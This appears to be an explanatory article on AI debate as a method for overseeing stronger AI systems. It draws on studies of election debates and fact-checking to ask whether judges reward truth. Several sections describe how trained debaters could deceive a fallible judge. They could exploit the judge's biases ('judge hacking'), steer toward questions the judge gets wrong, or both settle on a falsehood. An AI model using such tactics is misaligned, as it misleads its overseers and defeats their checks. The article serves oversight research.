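# What evidence on audience persuasion implies for AI debate as a way to oversee stronger systems

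## What is AI debate, and what does it assume about its judge?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tried it with human and machine judges, with mixed results. Its success depends on whether an audience that hears both sides tends to end up believing the true one, a question that lawyers and students of politics have argued about for much longer.

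### The supervision problem

Debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Developers train current models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. These judges can only reward code for looking right, so the model learns to write code that looks right, whether or not it runs.

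Irving, Christiano and Amodei arrived at debate by asking what happens as tasks get harder to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. Other tasks are beyond the person's ability but easy to judge, such as a robot's backflip. Still other tasks produce answers with flaws too subtle for a person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might itself be subtly wrong, and so might a criticism of that criticism. In a debate, this exchange continues until it reaches a point simple enough for the judge to decide.

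### How the game works

The basic version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (a "zero-sum" reward), and training adjusts each debater to win more often.

The debaters can be two copies of one model, which keeps them equal in skill, and they improve by debating each other, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves. After training, the system can give the answer it would have had to defend without holding a debate.

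The paper's example is a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge has heard only a small part of what could be said about the two places, but if both debaters are good, that part is informative, because Alice would have used a better objection if she had one.

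A more exact example shows why Irving and colleagues thought a weak judge could supervise a much stronger system. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million (there are 78,498). The judge cannot count them, but Alice must split her total into a count for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty splits they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues generalised this into a theorem. With perfect debaters and a judge limited to quick computations, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. A judge who checks a single proposed answer, with no opponent to challenge it, can settle only questions in the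 class NP, which is presumably much smaller.

They called this only an analogy. The judge in the theorem never makes a mistake about the last step, but human judges do. Few real disputes also divide as neatly as a range of numbers.

### The central assumption

Debate therefore depends on a claim about the judge, which the 2018 paper states directly: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Lying here means arguing for the false answer, whatever the AI system believes or intends. If the claim holds, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, but if not, training rewards convincing falsehoods. One can quantify the claim as the truth advantage, which is how much more often a true answer wins than a false one argued with equal skill. Skill has to be equal because a strong debater can beat a weak one while arguing for either answer.

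Irving and colleagues considered the claim empirical and gave reasons to worry about it. People tend to judge an argument by whether it fits what they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

The hopeful view is that an equally skilled opponent is the best check on a liar, because the opponent can find the flaw in the liar's argument and gains by exposing it. Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, gave this answer to the worry about manipulation in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He added that judges can insist on rules of good faith, which the opponent helps to enforce.

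Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Debaters trained against a fallible judge may learn judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting flaws in its judgement rather than by giving a better answer.

### What Irving and Askell wanted to know about people

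A year after the original proposal, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that machine-learning research could not settle which of these views was right, because so much of the uncertainty concerns the human judge. They described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when the bias is pointed out could finish a debate with a sounder opinion, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would teach the debaters to confirm it. They suspected that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the verdicts of those below it. They admitted that this was an intuition and that they did not know on which side people fall.

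They proposed to find out by having people play every part, including the debaters. For each kind of question and each kind of judge, the experimenter would ask whether "the winning debate strategy" is honest. If the debaters were picked at random, honesty might win only because most people are poor liars. People might learn to lie well with practice, and an AI system gets a great deal of practice.

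Irving and Askell applied this suspicion to their own results. In one game, two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, before a judge who could see at most a pixel or two. The honest player usually won. But the judge could ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in fifteen seconds, which a human liar would struggle to do and an AI system might not. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate, they let the judges ask questions throughout, and every judge chose correctly. These were informal trials among colleagues, so they show how much the format can matter but are very weak evidence of how often the honest debater wins.

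Irving and Askell asked how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be identified, preferably without an answer key, and whether training, calmer debates or panels in place of individuals would help. They singled out one further question, whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, as necessary for trusting the method. Researchers can measure skill only where they know the answers, but debate is meant to help where nobody does. The gap in knowledge about judges remains. *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), which Irving co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others, calls the cognitive and social properties of human judgements "strikingly under-examined".

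### Why average accuracy is not enough

The obvious thing to measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. Call it *a*, and suppose that one debater argues for the true answer and an equally skilled one for the false answer. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1. The truthful debater wins with probability *a* and loses with probability 1 − *a*, so on average it earns

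*a* × (+1) + (1 − *a*) × (−1) = 2*a* − 1.

The debater with the false answer receives the opposite amount, 1 − 2*a*. If the judge is right half the time, both receive zero on average and training does not favour truth. At 70% accuracy, the truthful debater receives an average of 0.4 per question. The truth advantage is also 2*a* − 1. In this example, true answers win 70% of the time and false ones 30%, a difference of 40 percentage points.

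A judge who is right 70% of the time would push steadily towards honesty if that accuracy held on every question. But a judge could also average 70% over ten questions by being right 80% of the time on eight of them and 30% of the time on the other two.

| | Eight questions | Two questions | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Reward for arguing the true answer | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.40 |
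| Reward for arguing the false answer | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.40 |
| Reward for telling the truth on the eight and lying on the two | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.56 |

A debater free to choose its side scores 0.40 per question if it always tells the truth and 0.56 if it lies on the two questions where the judge is weak. It can discover this by trial and error, without a theory of the judge. The 2018 design gives debaters this freedom and even lets them give the same answer, which Irving and colleagues liked because it means nobody has to lie. But on those two questions, each debater does better with the false answer whatever its opponent does. It wins more often than it loses against a truthful opponent, and it draws against one that also gives the false answer, where telling the truth would usually lose. Training would therefore tend to leave both debaters agreeing on the falsehood, with nobody to argue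 for the true answer.

Adding judges does not necessarily help either, because a majority vote reduces random mistakes but makes the mistakes that most judges tend to make more frequent. If three judges of this kind vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time on the eight questions and about 22% of the time on the two. Average accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, but the reward for lying on the two questions also rises, from 0.4 to nearly 0.6.

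The pattern of a judge's errors matters at least as much as their number. The small experiment in the 2018 paper already had such a pattern. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. But its mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, whereas the successful lies clustered on 8s and 9s. The liar was particularly successful at passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that barred the debaters from revealing blank pixels. That explanation is plausible, and one would expect a weak spot to arise this way, from some feature of the set-up that nobody had thought about.

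Debaters may also change which questions the judge faces. A long debate breaks a large question into smaller ones. Irving points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) that trained debaters could steer towards the small share of questions that people get wrong. In the example above, if steering raised the share of weak questions from two in ten to six in ten, the same judge's average would fall to 50% and the truth advantage would disappear. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

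Most debate experiments do not test for this, because the experimenter assigns the sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own study in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their results concern the average case rather than the worst case an adversary could find.

### What studies measure, and against what

Research on persuasion reports at least three different things that are easily confused: whether an audience changed its views, whether it moved toward the truth, and whether it chose the true side. Suppose a hundred people hear a debate, and thirty of them hold the true answer beforehand and forty-five afterwards. The audience moved toward the truth, but most of it still chose the false side. If ninety people hold the true answer beforehand and eighty afterwards, judge accuracy is still fairly high at 80%,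 but the debate lowered it. Twenty people could also switch in each direction, so that many change their minds but the totals stay the same.

A debater's reward depends only on the verdict, so *a* in the formula 2*a* − 1 is the share of judges who chose the true side. That share doesn't show what the debate contributed, because some judges may have known the answer already. To measure that contribution, an experimenter also needs to know what each judge believed before hearing the arguments. A change in belief alone is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, though it may be all that anyone can record when a political question has no agreed answer. Such a change can have little to do with truth. When Liu and colleagues added rhetorical tricks sometimes to the true side of a debate and sometimes to the false side, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side had them.

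Debate's accuracy is usually compared with that of consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single consultant argues to the judge, and a coin toss decides whether it must defend the right answer or the wrong one. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person must rate a single expert that may be misleading them. They allowed the consultant twice as many words per turn as each debater, so that the judge could read equally long arguments in both conditions. Judges in their experiment were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and given this design, the difference is mostly the effect of having an opponent. It does not show that debate is better than leaving the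 judge alone with the question, so some later studies also record judges' unaided answers.

Experiments also differ in what puts the judge at a disadvantage. In an information gap, the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues, for example, let debaters read a short story but showed the judge only brief quotations from it, which the software verified as genuine. In a capability gap, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but reasons less well. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 using an information gap as a stand-in for a capability gap, because AI systems were then weaker than people at most tasks.

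The substitution is convenient, but it may make debate look more effective than it is. A debater can help a judge who hasn't seen the story simply by quoting the right passage, but when nothing is hidden, the help has to come from the argument itself, and the judge has to be able to follow it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that debate has made no difference most often in experiments where nothing is hidden. These experiments are also closer to the problem that debate was meant to solve, since a person overseeing a stronger system may have every relevant document and still be unable to work out which debater is right.

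## Do televised debates reward the more truthful speaker?

People who watch a televised election debate are in roughly the position of a judge facing a capability gap. They hear everything the candidates say, but few of them can tell whether a figure about the budget is right. If truth has an advantage in front of such an audience, the more truthful candidate should tend to gain from the debate. Researchers have mostly studied related questions: whether debates change votes, what viewers learn from them, and what makes viewers think one side won.

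### Whether debates change votes

*How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2023) provides the broadest evidence. It combines surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017, with 253,000 observations. Interviewers asked a new group of people each day before an election how they intended to vote, then asked the same people after the election how they had voted. Voters counted as consistent if their two answers matched. Anyone undecided in the first interview counted as inconsistent.

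Sixty days before an election, 71% of voters stated an intention that matched the vote they later reported, and on the last day 88% did. So at least 17% of voters settled on their choice during the final two months. The other 12% may have decided at the last moment, or some may have misreported their vote, so the share of late deciders is between 17% and 29%. This leaves many voters whom a debate could persuade.

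To measure how many voters debates persuade, Le Pennec and Pons ran an event study of 56 debates between candidates for president or prime minister, from 31 of the elections and seven of the countries. An event study compares people interviewed just before an event with people interviewed just after it. If a debate changes a voter's choice for good, the candidate she names the day before will differ from the one she later votes for, but the candidate she names the day after will match. A persuasive debate should therefore cause a sudden rise in the share of voters whose stated choice matches their later vote.

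Consistency also rises without any debate as the election gets closer. But the debates took place from 5 to 44 days before the vote, so Le Pennec and Pons could estimate the normal level of consistency for each day of a campaign and look for an extra rise after a debate. Their measure also detects persuasion when debates push voters in opposite directions. If half the debates helped the incumbent and half helped a challenger, the incumbent's average support would not change, but consistency would rise after each debate.

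The share of voters whose stated choice matched their eventual vote did not rise after debates. In the three days after a debate, it was 0.7 percentage points lower on average than on the day of the debate, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimates rule out, at the 95% confidence level, an increase of more than 0.5 points, which is about 3% of the 17-point rise over the two months before the election. Le Pennec and Pons also found no reliable increase when they looked separately at people who watched the debates, young voters, voters with weak party ties, first debates and close races.

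Some voters may have briefly changed their choice, since the candidates' vote shares changed by about 1.4 points more per day than usual in the days after a debate. This result was borderline statistically significant, and the changes did not bring the shares any closer to the final result. The finding also comes from established democracies, where voters have many other sources of information. Le Pennec and Pons cite experiments in low-income democracies where debates between parliamentary candidates substantially affected votes, and suggest that scarce information may be the reason.

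An event study also cannot detect how debates affect candidates beforehand. A politician who expects to face an opponent on television may drop a claim that the opponent could easily refute. Debates would then make candidates more truthful even if they changed no votes on the night, and the designers of AI debate hope training will have a similar effect on the debaters. Le Pennec and Pons compared voters before and after debates, not elections with and without debates, so their result does not rule out this effect.

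### Learning without switching

Earlier research was more favorable to debates. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Benoit, Hansen and Verser pooled the results of existing studies (33 of them, according to Reason's *Are Presidential Debates Always a Waste of Time?*). They found that watching American presidential debates increased viewers' knowledge of the issues and the number of issues they used to evaluate the candidates. Debates also changed impressions of the candidates' character, though not of their competence, and could change which candidate viewers preferred. The first debate in a series affected that preference more than later ones did.

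The last of these findings is hard to reconcile with the null result. Le Pennec and Pons blame the design of many earlier studies, which compared opinion before and after a debate in one or a few elections without accounting for existing trends. If undecided voters drift towards the challenger all month, this comparison wrongly attributes some of the drift to the debate. Timing may also matter. One laboratory experiment on the final debate of 2004 found large effects on opinions of the candidates, but it measured them immediately, and Le Pennec and Pons infer that such effects fade within a day or so.

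Another explanation is that people can change their opinion of a candidate without changing their vote. A guest in the Niskanen Center's *how presidential debates influence voters* said that people who watched Fox News's discussion after debates between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton came to like Trump more, and people who watched MSNBC's came to like Clinton more, but neither group changed its vote.

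The gain in knowledge is easier to accept, and it fits with the null result on votes. But knowing the issues in a campaign largely means knowing what the candidates propose. A viewer may learn that a candidate promised to eliminate the American budget deficit by ending foreign aid without learning that foreign aid is far too small to cover the deficit. A judge in an AI debate needs the second kind of knowledge.

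### Kennedy, Nixon and the radio audience

According to a famous story, people who heard the first debate of the 1960 presidential campaign on the radio thought Richard Nixon had won, while people who watched it on television, and saw him looking pale and unwell, preferred John F. Kennedy. If the story is true, it suggests that viewers respond to appearances, since both audiences heard the same words.

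The original evidence was weak. It came mainly from a survey by Sindlinger, a market-research firm, that included fewer than 300 radio listeners. Vancil and Pendell pointed out in 1987 that nobody had shown that these listeners resembled the television audience. Most American homes had a television by 1960, and people who relied on the radio were probably more rural and more Protestant, and so more inclined to favour Nixon over a Catholic candidate before the debate. Such differences could explain the whole result.

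Druckman (2003) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to watch or listen to a recording of the debate. Viewers were more likely than listeners to think that Kennedy had won, and they relied more on their impressions of the candidates' personalities. So pictures can change people's verdicts, whether or not they did in 1960. But viewers also learned more from the debate than listeners did, so it is hard to dismiss the pictures as a distraction. We can't tell from the experiment which group judged better, because there was no correct answer to who won.

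### What other viewers seem to think

Other people's reactions have a larger documented effect. Televised debates often have a live audience, whose laughter and applause help make a good line famous, such as Lloyd Bentsen's "You're no Jack Kennedy" to Dan Quayle in 1988. Steven Fein, a social psychologist, argued in MPR News' *Can Americans live without political theater?* (2011) that these moments can lead viewers at home to overestimate how much people agree.

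*Social Influence on Political Judgments* (Fein, Goethals and Kugler, 2007) reports four experiments on what sways viewers' judgements of debates. In two of them, some participants watched an intact debate and others watched a version without the memorable one-liners or without the audience's reaction to them. In another, participants saw on screen what they believed were their fellow viewers' ratings. In the last, the researchers planted people in the room to react during a live election debate. Judgements of the candidates' performance shifted substantially in all four experiments.

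The experiment with on-screen ratings used excerpts from a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Participants watched in groups of 15 to 20 and turned dials to record their approval. A line on the screen supposedly showed the group's average, but the researchers had programmed it in advance. Participants thought that whichever candidate the line favoured had done better. Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011) objected in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates* that the debate was old, that the participants had no stake in it, and that turning their own dials drew their attention to the line.

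Their own experiment avoided these problems. On 29 April 2010, 150 students at a British university watched the last debate of the general election campaign live in two lecture theatres, believing they were in a study of memory. Both groups saw a moving line across the broadcast, which they thought showed the average reaction of undecided voters. One of the researchers was controlling it from his office. The line favoured Gordon Brown, the prime minister, in one room and Nick Clegg, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, in the other. When the favoured man spoke, the line climbed 25% more steeply and fell 25% less steeply than it otherwise would have. The researchers did the reverse for the other speakers. Afterwards the students said who they thought had won.

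| Thought that the winner was | Line favoured Brown | Line favoured Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Nick Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| David Cameron | 13% | 4% |

The share naming Brown differed by 38 points between two groups who had heard the same arguments. The line was against Cameron, the Conservative leader, in both groups, and he did badly in both, although he won the debate in larger polls. Only 13% of the students were sure that someone had manipulated the line, and leaving out everyone who suspected it did not change the pattern. The line even influenced students who said they disagreed with it, so telling viewers to ignore such a display might not help much.

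Students' prior preferences were the best predictor of whom they named as the winner, ahead of the line. Of those who had favoured Clegg, 75% thought he won, and 60% of those who had favoured Brown thought Brown did. Davis and colleagues could not measure how long the line's effect lasted because they had to explain the deception to the students straight afterwards. The line did change which leader students wanted as prime minister, but real debates have little effect after a day or two, so that change may not have lasted until polling day.

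The lines that broadcasters use show the reactions of very few people. ITV's represented 20 undecided voters in 2010. In 2008, CNN showed the reactions of 25 voters in Columbus, Ohio, to about 9.2 million viewers, according to SMU's *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone*. News stories published before a debate can also influence viewers. Kugler and Goethals (2008), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Debating*, found that predictions of how well a candidate would do affected how well viewers thought the candidate did. When a campaign lowered expectations for its own candidate, hoping that viewers would be pleasantly surprised, they generally thought the candidate performed poorly.

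In AI debate, this applies most obviously to panels of judges, because a majority vote relies on the judges making their mistakes independently. If the second and third judges can see the first judge's reaction and follow it, the panel appears to agree but is right exactly as often as the first judge alone. Keeping the judges apart until they have voted easily prevents this.

### Debates with a vote before and after

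An Oxford-style debate is closer to AI debate than an election debate is, because the two sides argue over a single motion and the audience votes on it. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. In each one, teams of two or three experts gave opening statements, argued with each other for about half an hour, and then summed up. The series polls the audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains more support wins. On the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", for example, the side in favour won by gaining 20 points, while the side against gained 5.

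Zhang and colleagues examined whether winners mostly press their own case or respond to the other side's. They looked for words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other team then used at least twice. Eventual winners took up more of their opponents' points in this way than losers did. The researchers read a sample of 50 such cases and found teams challenging the point in 26 and supporting it in 7. Most of the rest were not real examples of a team taking up a point. A statistical model using measures like these picked the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

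Audiences tended to favour the side that did more to challenge its opponent, which is mildly encouraging. But debaters can attack sound points as well as weak ones, and counting words does not distinguish a good rebuttal from a merely confident one.

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate what debaters said from how they said it, using 118 debates from the same series. A model that used only features of language, such as questions, numbers, pronouns and emotional words, identified 66.1% of the winners. A model that also estimated how strong each side's topics were identified 73.7%, or nine more debates. Winners used strong topics somewhat more often than losers. People who rated the topics without knowing the results also considered more of the winners' topics strong (44.4%, compared with 30.1% of the losers').

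So content matters to these audiences as well as delivery. But an argument classed as "strong" need not be true. In a debate on the death penalty, one speaker cited a 4.1% rate of error in capital convictions, and the model classed the argument as strong because arguments with similar features tend to be on the winning side. It would have done the same if the figure had been invented. The human raters also judged how persuasive a topic seemed, without checking any facts. Wang and colleagues therefore found that audiences respond to substance, but did not show that they respond to truth.

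Choosing the winner by the swing in audience opinion creates a further problem, because it favours the side with more people left to convert. Suppose the motion is true and 80% of the audience already accepts it, 5% reject it and 15% are undecided. After the debate, 82% accept it and 12% reject it. The false side wins because it gained seven points and the true side gained two. Training AI debaters on swings would therefore reward them for arguing the less popular answer, whether or not it was true.

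### Did the more accurate side win?

None of the research described here scores each side on the accuracy of its factual claims and tests whether the higher score predicts winning. Such a study would have to account for skill, because a well-prepared speaker may be both more accurate and more persuasive. Many of the motions in the Intelligence Squared debates also have no agreed answer, so a researcher could score individual claims but not say which side deserved to win.

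The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. In a 1976 debate with Jimmy Carter, President Gerald Ford said that "There is no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe". Pacific Standard's *Apparently Everybody Wins in Presidential Debates* recounts that journalists noted this was clearly false, Ford refused to admit the mistake, and analysts believe it hurt his campaign. But on this account the press did much of the correcting, and an AI debate has no press to interpret it for the judge. Stories like this also make lying look riskier than it may be, because false claims that nobody noticed do not become famous.

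Fewer experiments have tested debates in which one side is plainly wrong. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* reports that watching a debate that included science deniers worsened viewers' attitudes to vaccination, and that a rebuttal reduced this effect.

### From votes to factual verdicts

Deciding how to vote is different from deciding who is right about a fact. Suppose two candidates disagree about last year's unemployment rate in front of 100 viewers. Sixty viewers correctly work out who is right, but all 100 vote as they had planned because they care more about other things. An event study would find no effect, even though the viewers judged the factual question correctly 60% of the time, a truth advantage of 20 percentage points. If only 40 had worked it out, the truth advantage would be minus 20 points, and the votes would be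 the same.

The null result does count against two broader claims. The first is that election debates prove open argument corrects public error. The second is the fear that a gifted speaker can persuade a large audience of anything. Charismatic candidates presumably took part in some of the 56 debates, and those debates had no lasting effect on votes either.

Le Pennec and Pons offer several explanations for why voters don't change their minds, and two of them have quite different implications for a judge of AI debates. Voters may discount whatever candidates say because they expect it to be biased. A judge who did this to both AI debaters would keep the opinion he started with, or guess if he had none. Or voters may pay attention only to statements that match what they already believe. A judge who did this would do well when his prior belief was true and badly when it was false, so debaters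 could learn which falsehoods he would accept. Data on votes can't distinguish these two judges, because neither changes his mind.

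## Does being fact-checked cost a speaker the audience?

Researchers can't tell from votes whether viewers noticed that a candidate had a fact wrong, but they can survey viewers, as research on fact-checking does. A fact-check is a correction by a third party, usually a journalist, who compares a speaker's claim with the evidence and publishes the result. Several experiments have measured both what people believe after reading a fact-check and what they think of the speaker. People often accept the correction but keep supporting the speaker.

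### False figures in a French election

*Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment with 2,480 voters in five French regions where the far right was strong. It took place in March 2017, a month before the first round of the presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned the voters to four equal groups. The first read nothing. The second read three statements about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. The third read official facts on the same subjects, with no mention of her, and the fourth read her statements followed by the official facts.

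Le Pen's statements used false or misleading figures to support a conclusion. For example, she said that 99% of the migrants in pictures she had seen were men, and argued that men who leave their families behind are looking for money rather than fleeing persecution. According to the UN refugee agency, 58% of the people who crossed the Mediterranean in 2015 were men. She also said that 95% of foreigners who settle in France don't work. According to the national statistics institute, about 55% of immigrants didn't work, compared with 49% of the rest of the population.

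The results below come from *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (2017), a working paper by Guriev, Zhuravskaya and colleagues. The first column gives the level among people who read nothing, and the others give the percentage-point difference from that level.

| | Read nothing | Le Pen's statements | Official facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the share of men among refugees | 16% | no clear change | +44 | +31 |
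| Knew the share of immigrants who work | 8% | no clear change | +38 | +26 |
| Thought refugees come for economic reasons | 32% | +13 | no clear change | +7 |
| Intended to vote for Le Pen | 37% | +5 | +3 (may be chance) | +5 |

Voters learned a lot from the official facts, even right after reading Le Pen's version. But her statements raised her support by 5 points whether or not a correction followed.

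Barrera and colleagues compared the effects on knowledge and voting by calculating persuasion rates, which divide the effect of a text by the share of people it could still have affected. Of those who read nothing, 84% did not know the share of men. Reading both texts raised the proportion who knew it by 31 percentage points, so the texts gave the answer to 31/84, or 37%, of the people who would otherwise have lacked it. By the same calculation for voting, Le Pen's statements with the correction won over about 8% of the people who would not otherwise have supported her.

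The third row of the table may matter most for a judge. Le Pen used her figures to argue that refugees come for economic reasons, and the correction undid only about half of her effect on people's belief in this claim. Many readers apparently still believed her conclusion after they stopped believing the figure. Her statements also seem to have made the facts harder to learn, since people who read both her statements and the official facts were 13 points less likely to know the share of men than people who read only the official facts.

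The result on voting is less certain than the result on knowledge. The 5-point effects are statistically significant only after adjusting for how people voted in 2012, and they are not statistically distinguishable from the 3-point effect of the official facts alone. The experiment found no sign that the correction reduced support for Le Pen, but it does not rule out a small reduction. The correction was also mild, since it listed the official figures without saying that Le Pen was wrong, and a generous reader could take "99%" to mean "mostly".

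### Why her support did not fall

Barrera and colleagues suggest that the explanation is salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in people's minds. Le Pen was strongly identified with opposition to immigration, so any text about immigration, true or false, may remind voters of a reason to support her. Official facts would then lower her support by correcting exaggerated beliefs about immigrants, but also raise it by drawing attention to immigration. Distrust of official statistics among her sympathisers can't be the main explanation, because people who read both texts moved towards the official figures and away from hers.

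The best evidence for this account comes from people who read only official statistics and none of Le Pen's statements. Before the experiment, 63% of the voters overestimated unemployment among immigrants. Among these voters, reading the statistics alone raised support for Le Pen by about 5 points. A rival explanation is that her statements made her seem more moderate than her father, who had led the party before her. That could explain the rise in support among people who read her statements, with or without the correction, but not the rise among people who read only the statistics.

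The team also found that, with people's factual beliefs held constant, the official facts raised Le Pen's support across the whole sample. This is weaker evidence because the texts had changed those beliefs, and holding constant something an experiment has changed can make comparisons misleading. Guriev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to separate the possible mechanisms.

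Salience should matter less in an AI debate about a single fact, because the question already determines what is at issue. It could matter more when the judge has to weigh several considerations. In the debate over where to go on holiday, suppose Bob claims that it never rains in Bali, and Alice correctly replies that Bali has a rainy season. The judge now knows Bob was wrong, but she is also thinking about the weather, which is still better in Bali than in Alaska.

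### Supporters who accept the correction

Two American studies used corrections that directly contradicted the speaker, and both found that the corrections reduced belief in the false claims but had little effect on support for the speaker. In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) showed 1,776 people four true statements that Donald Trump had made in 2015 and four false ones, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Half the participants saw the statements with Trump's name and half without it. They then read an explanation of why each statement was true or false.

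Belief in the false statements fell sharply among both Democrats and Republicans, though it partly returned after a week. Among Trump's Republican supporters, the size of a person's change in belief was not reliably related to changes in their feelings about him or their intention to vote for him. Their intention to vote for him fell slightly, but it fell just as much when the statements were not attributed to him, so learning that he had been wrong probably did not cause the drop.

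Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran two experiments during the 2016 campaign. In the first, people read a news article about Trump's claims that crime was rising. Some versions added FBI statistics showing a long decline, and some of those also quoted his campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the statistics. Participants rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, where 5 meant it had risen a lot. Among Trump supporters in one of the two samples, the average answer was 4.17 without the statistics, 3.31 with them, and 3.62 when Manafort rejected them, so his denial weakened the correction but did not cancel it. Opinions of Trump did not change.

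Trump's supporters also rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it contained the fact-check, even though they learned from the correction. If judges of AI debates react this way, a debater who corrects a popular falsehood could make the judge's beliefs more accurate but lose some of the judge's goodwill.

Participants in the second experiment watched the first debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton on the night it took place, then read Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half of them also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. This correction made Trump's supporters more accurate about unemployment, but five days later it had not changed their opinion of him or their intended vote. Those who had read it were, however, slightly less likely to say he had won the debate. Deciding who won a debate is closer to the judge's task in an AI debate than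 deciding how to vote, so this small effect may be more relevant than the two null results.

### When a correction does cost support

Swire and colleagues had balanced four false statements with four true ones, so confirming the true ones may have repaired any damage from correcting the false ones. Aird, Ecker and colleagues tested this in *Does truth matter to voters?* (2018), with 370 Australians and real statements by either Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister, or Bill Shorten, then opposition leader. Shorten had said, for example, that nine in ten Australians spend more than 90 minutes a day commuting, when fewer than two in ten do. Participants saw four false statements along with either four true ones or only one.

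Support for the politician did not change when half the statements were false. It fell when four out of five were false, even among people who favoured the politician's party. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the politician dropped from 48 to 39. But Aird and colleagues also report an unpublished American study of Trump and Bernie Sanders in which the same ratio lowered feelings only from 45 to 43. They suggest that stronger party divisions in the United States may explain the difference.

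If loyalty protects established politicians, corrections should hurt newcomers more. *Fact‐checking election‐campaign misinformation* (2024) describes a simulated election in an unfamiliar country, in which 406 people judged fictional candidates. Uncorrected misleading statements improved people's feelings towards right-leaning candidates and won those candidates votes. Corrections had large effects. The setting resembles AI debate in one respect, which is that a judge usually has no history with either debater.

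The clearest case of a fact-check changing an audience's verdict is Wintersieck (2017), *Real-time fact-checking can change people's opinion about a candidate*. She showed 321 people an edited debate between Chris Christie and Barbara Buono, the candidates for governor of New Jersey in 2013. In nine versions, an on-screen banner assessed the accuracy of a candidate's statements. When the banner confirmed the statements, viewers rated the candidate's performance higher and were more likely to name that candidate the winner. When it rated them false, viewers rated the performance lower and were less likely to name that candidate the winner. The fact-checks also changed how viewers intended to vote. A rating of "half true" had the same effect as no rating.

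These effects are much larger than those in the studies of Trump. Wintersieck reports that independents were 40% less likely to vote for the Republican when the banner described his statements as mostly false. But she divided 321 people among at least ten versions, leaving about 30 for each and fewer once she splits them by party, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Nyhan and colleagues add that she recruited students and used a state election, where opinions may be less settled. Participants in the other studies also usually had an opinion of the politician already, whereas her viewers were closer to a judge of an AI debate because they read the verdict on a claim while they were forming their opinion of the performance.

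### How much people learn

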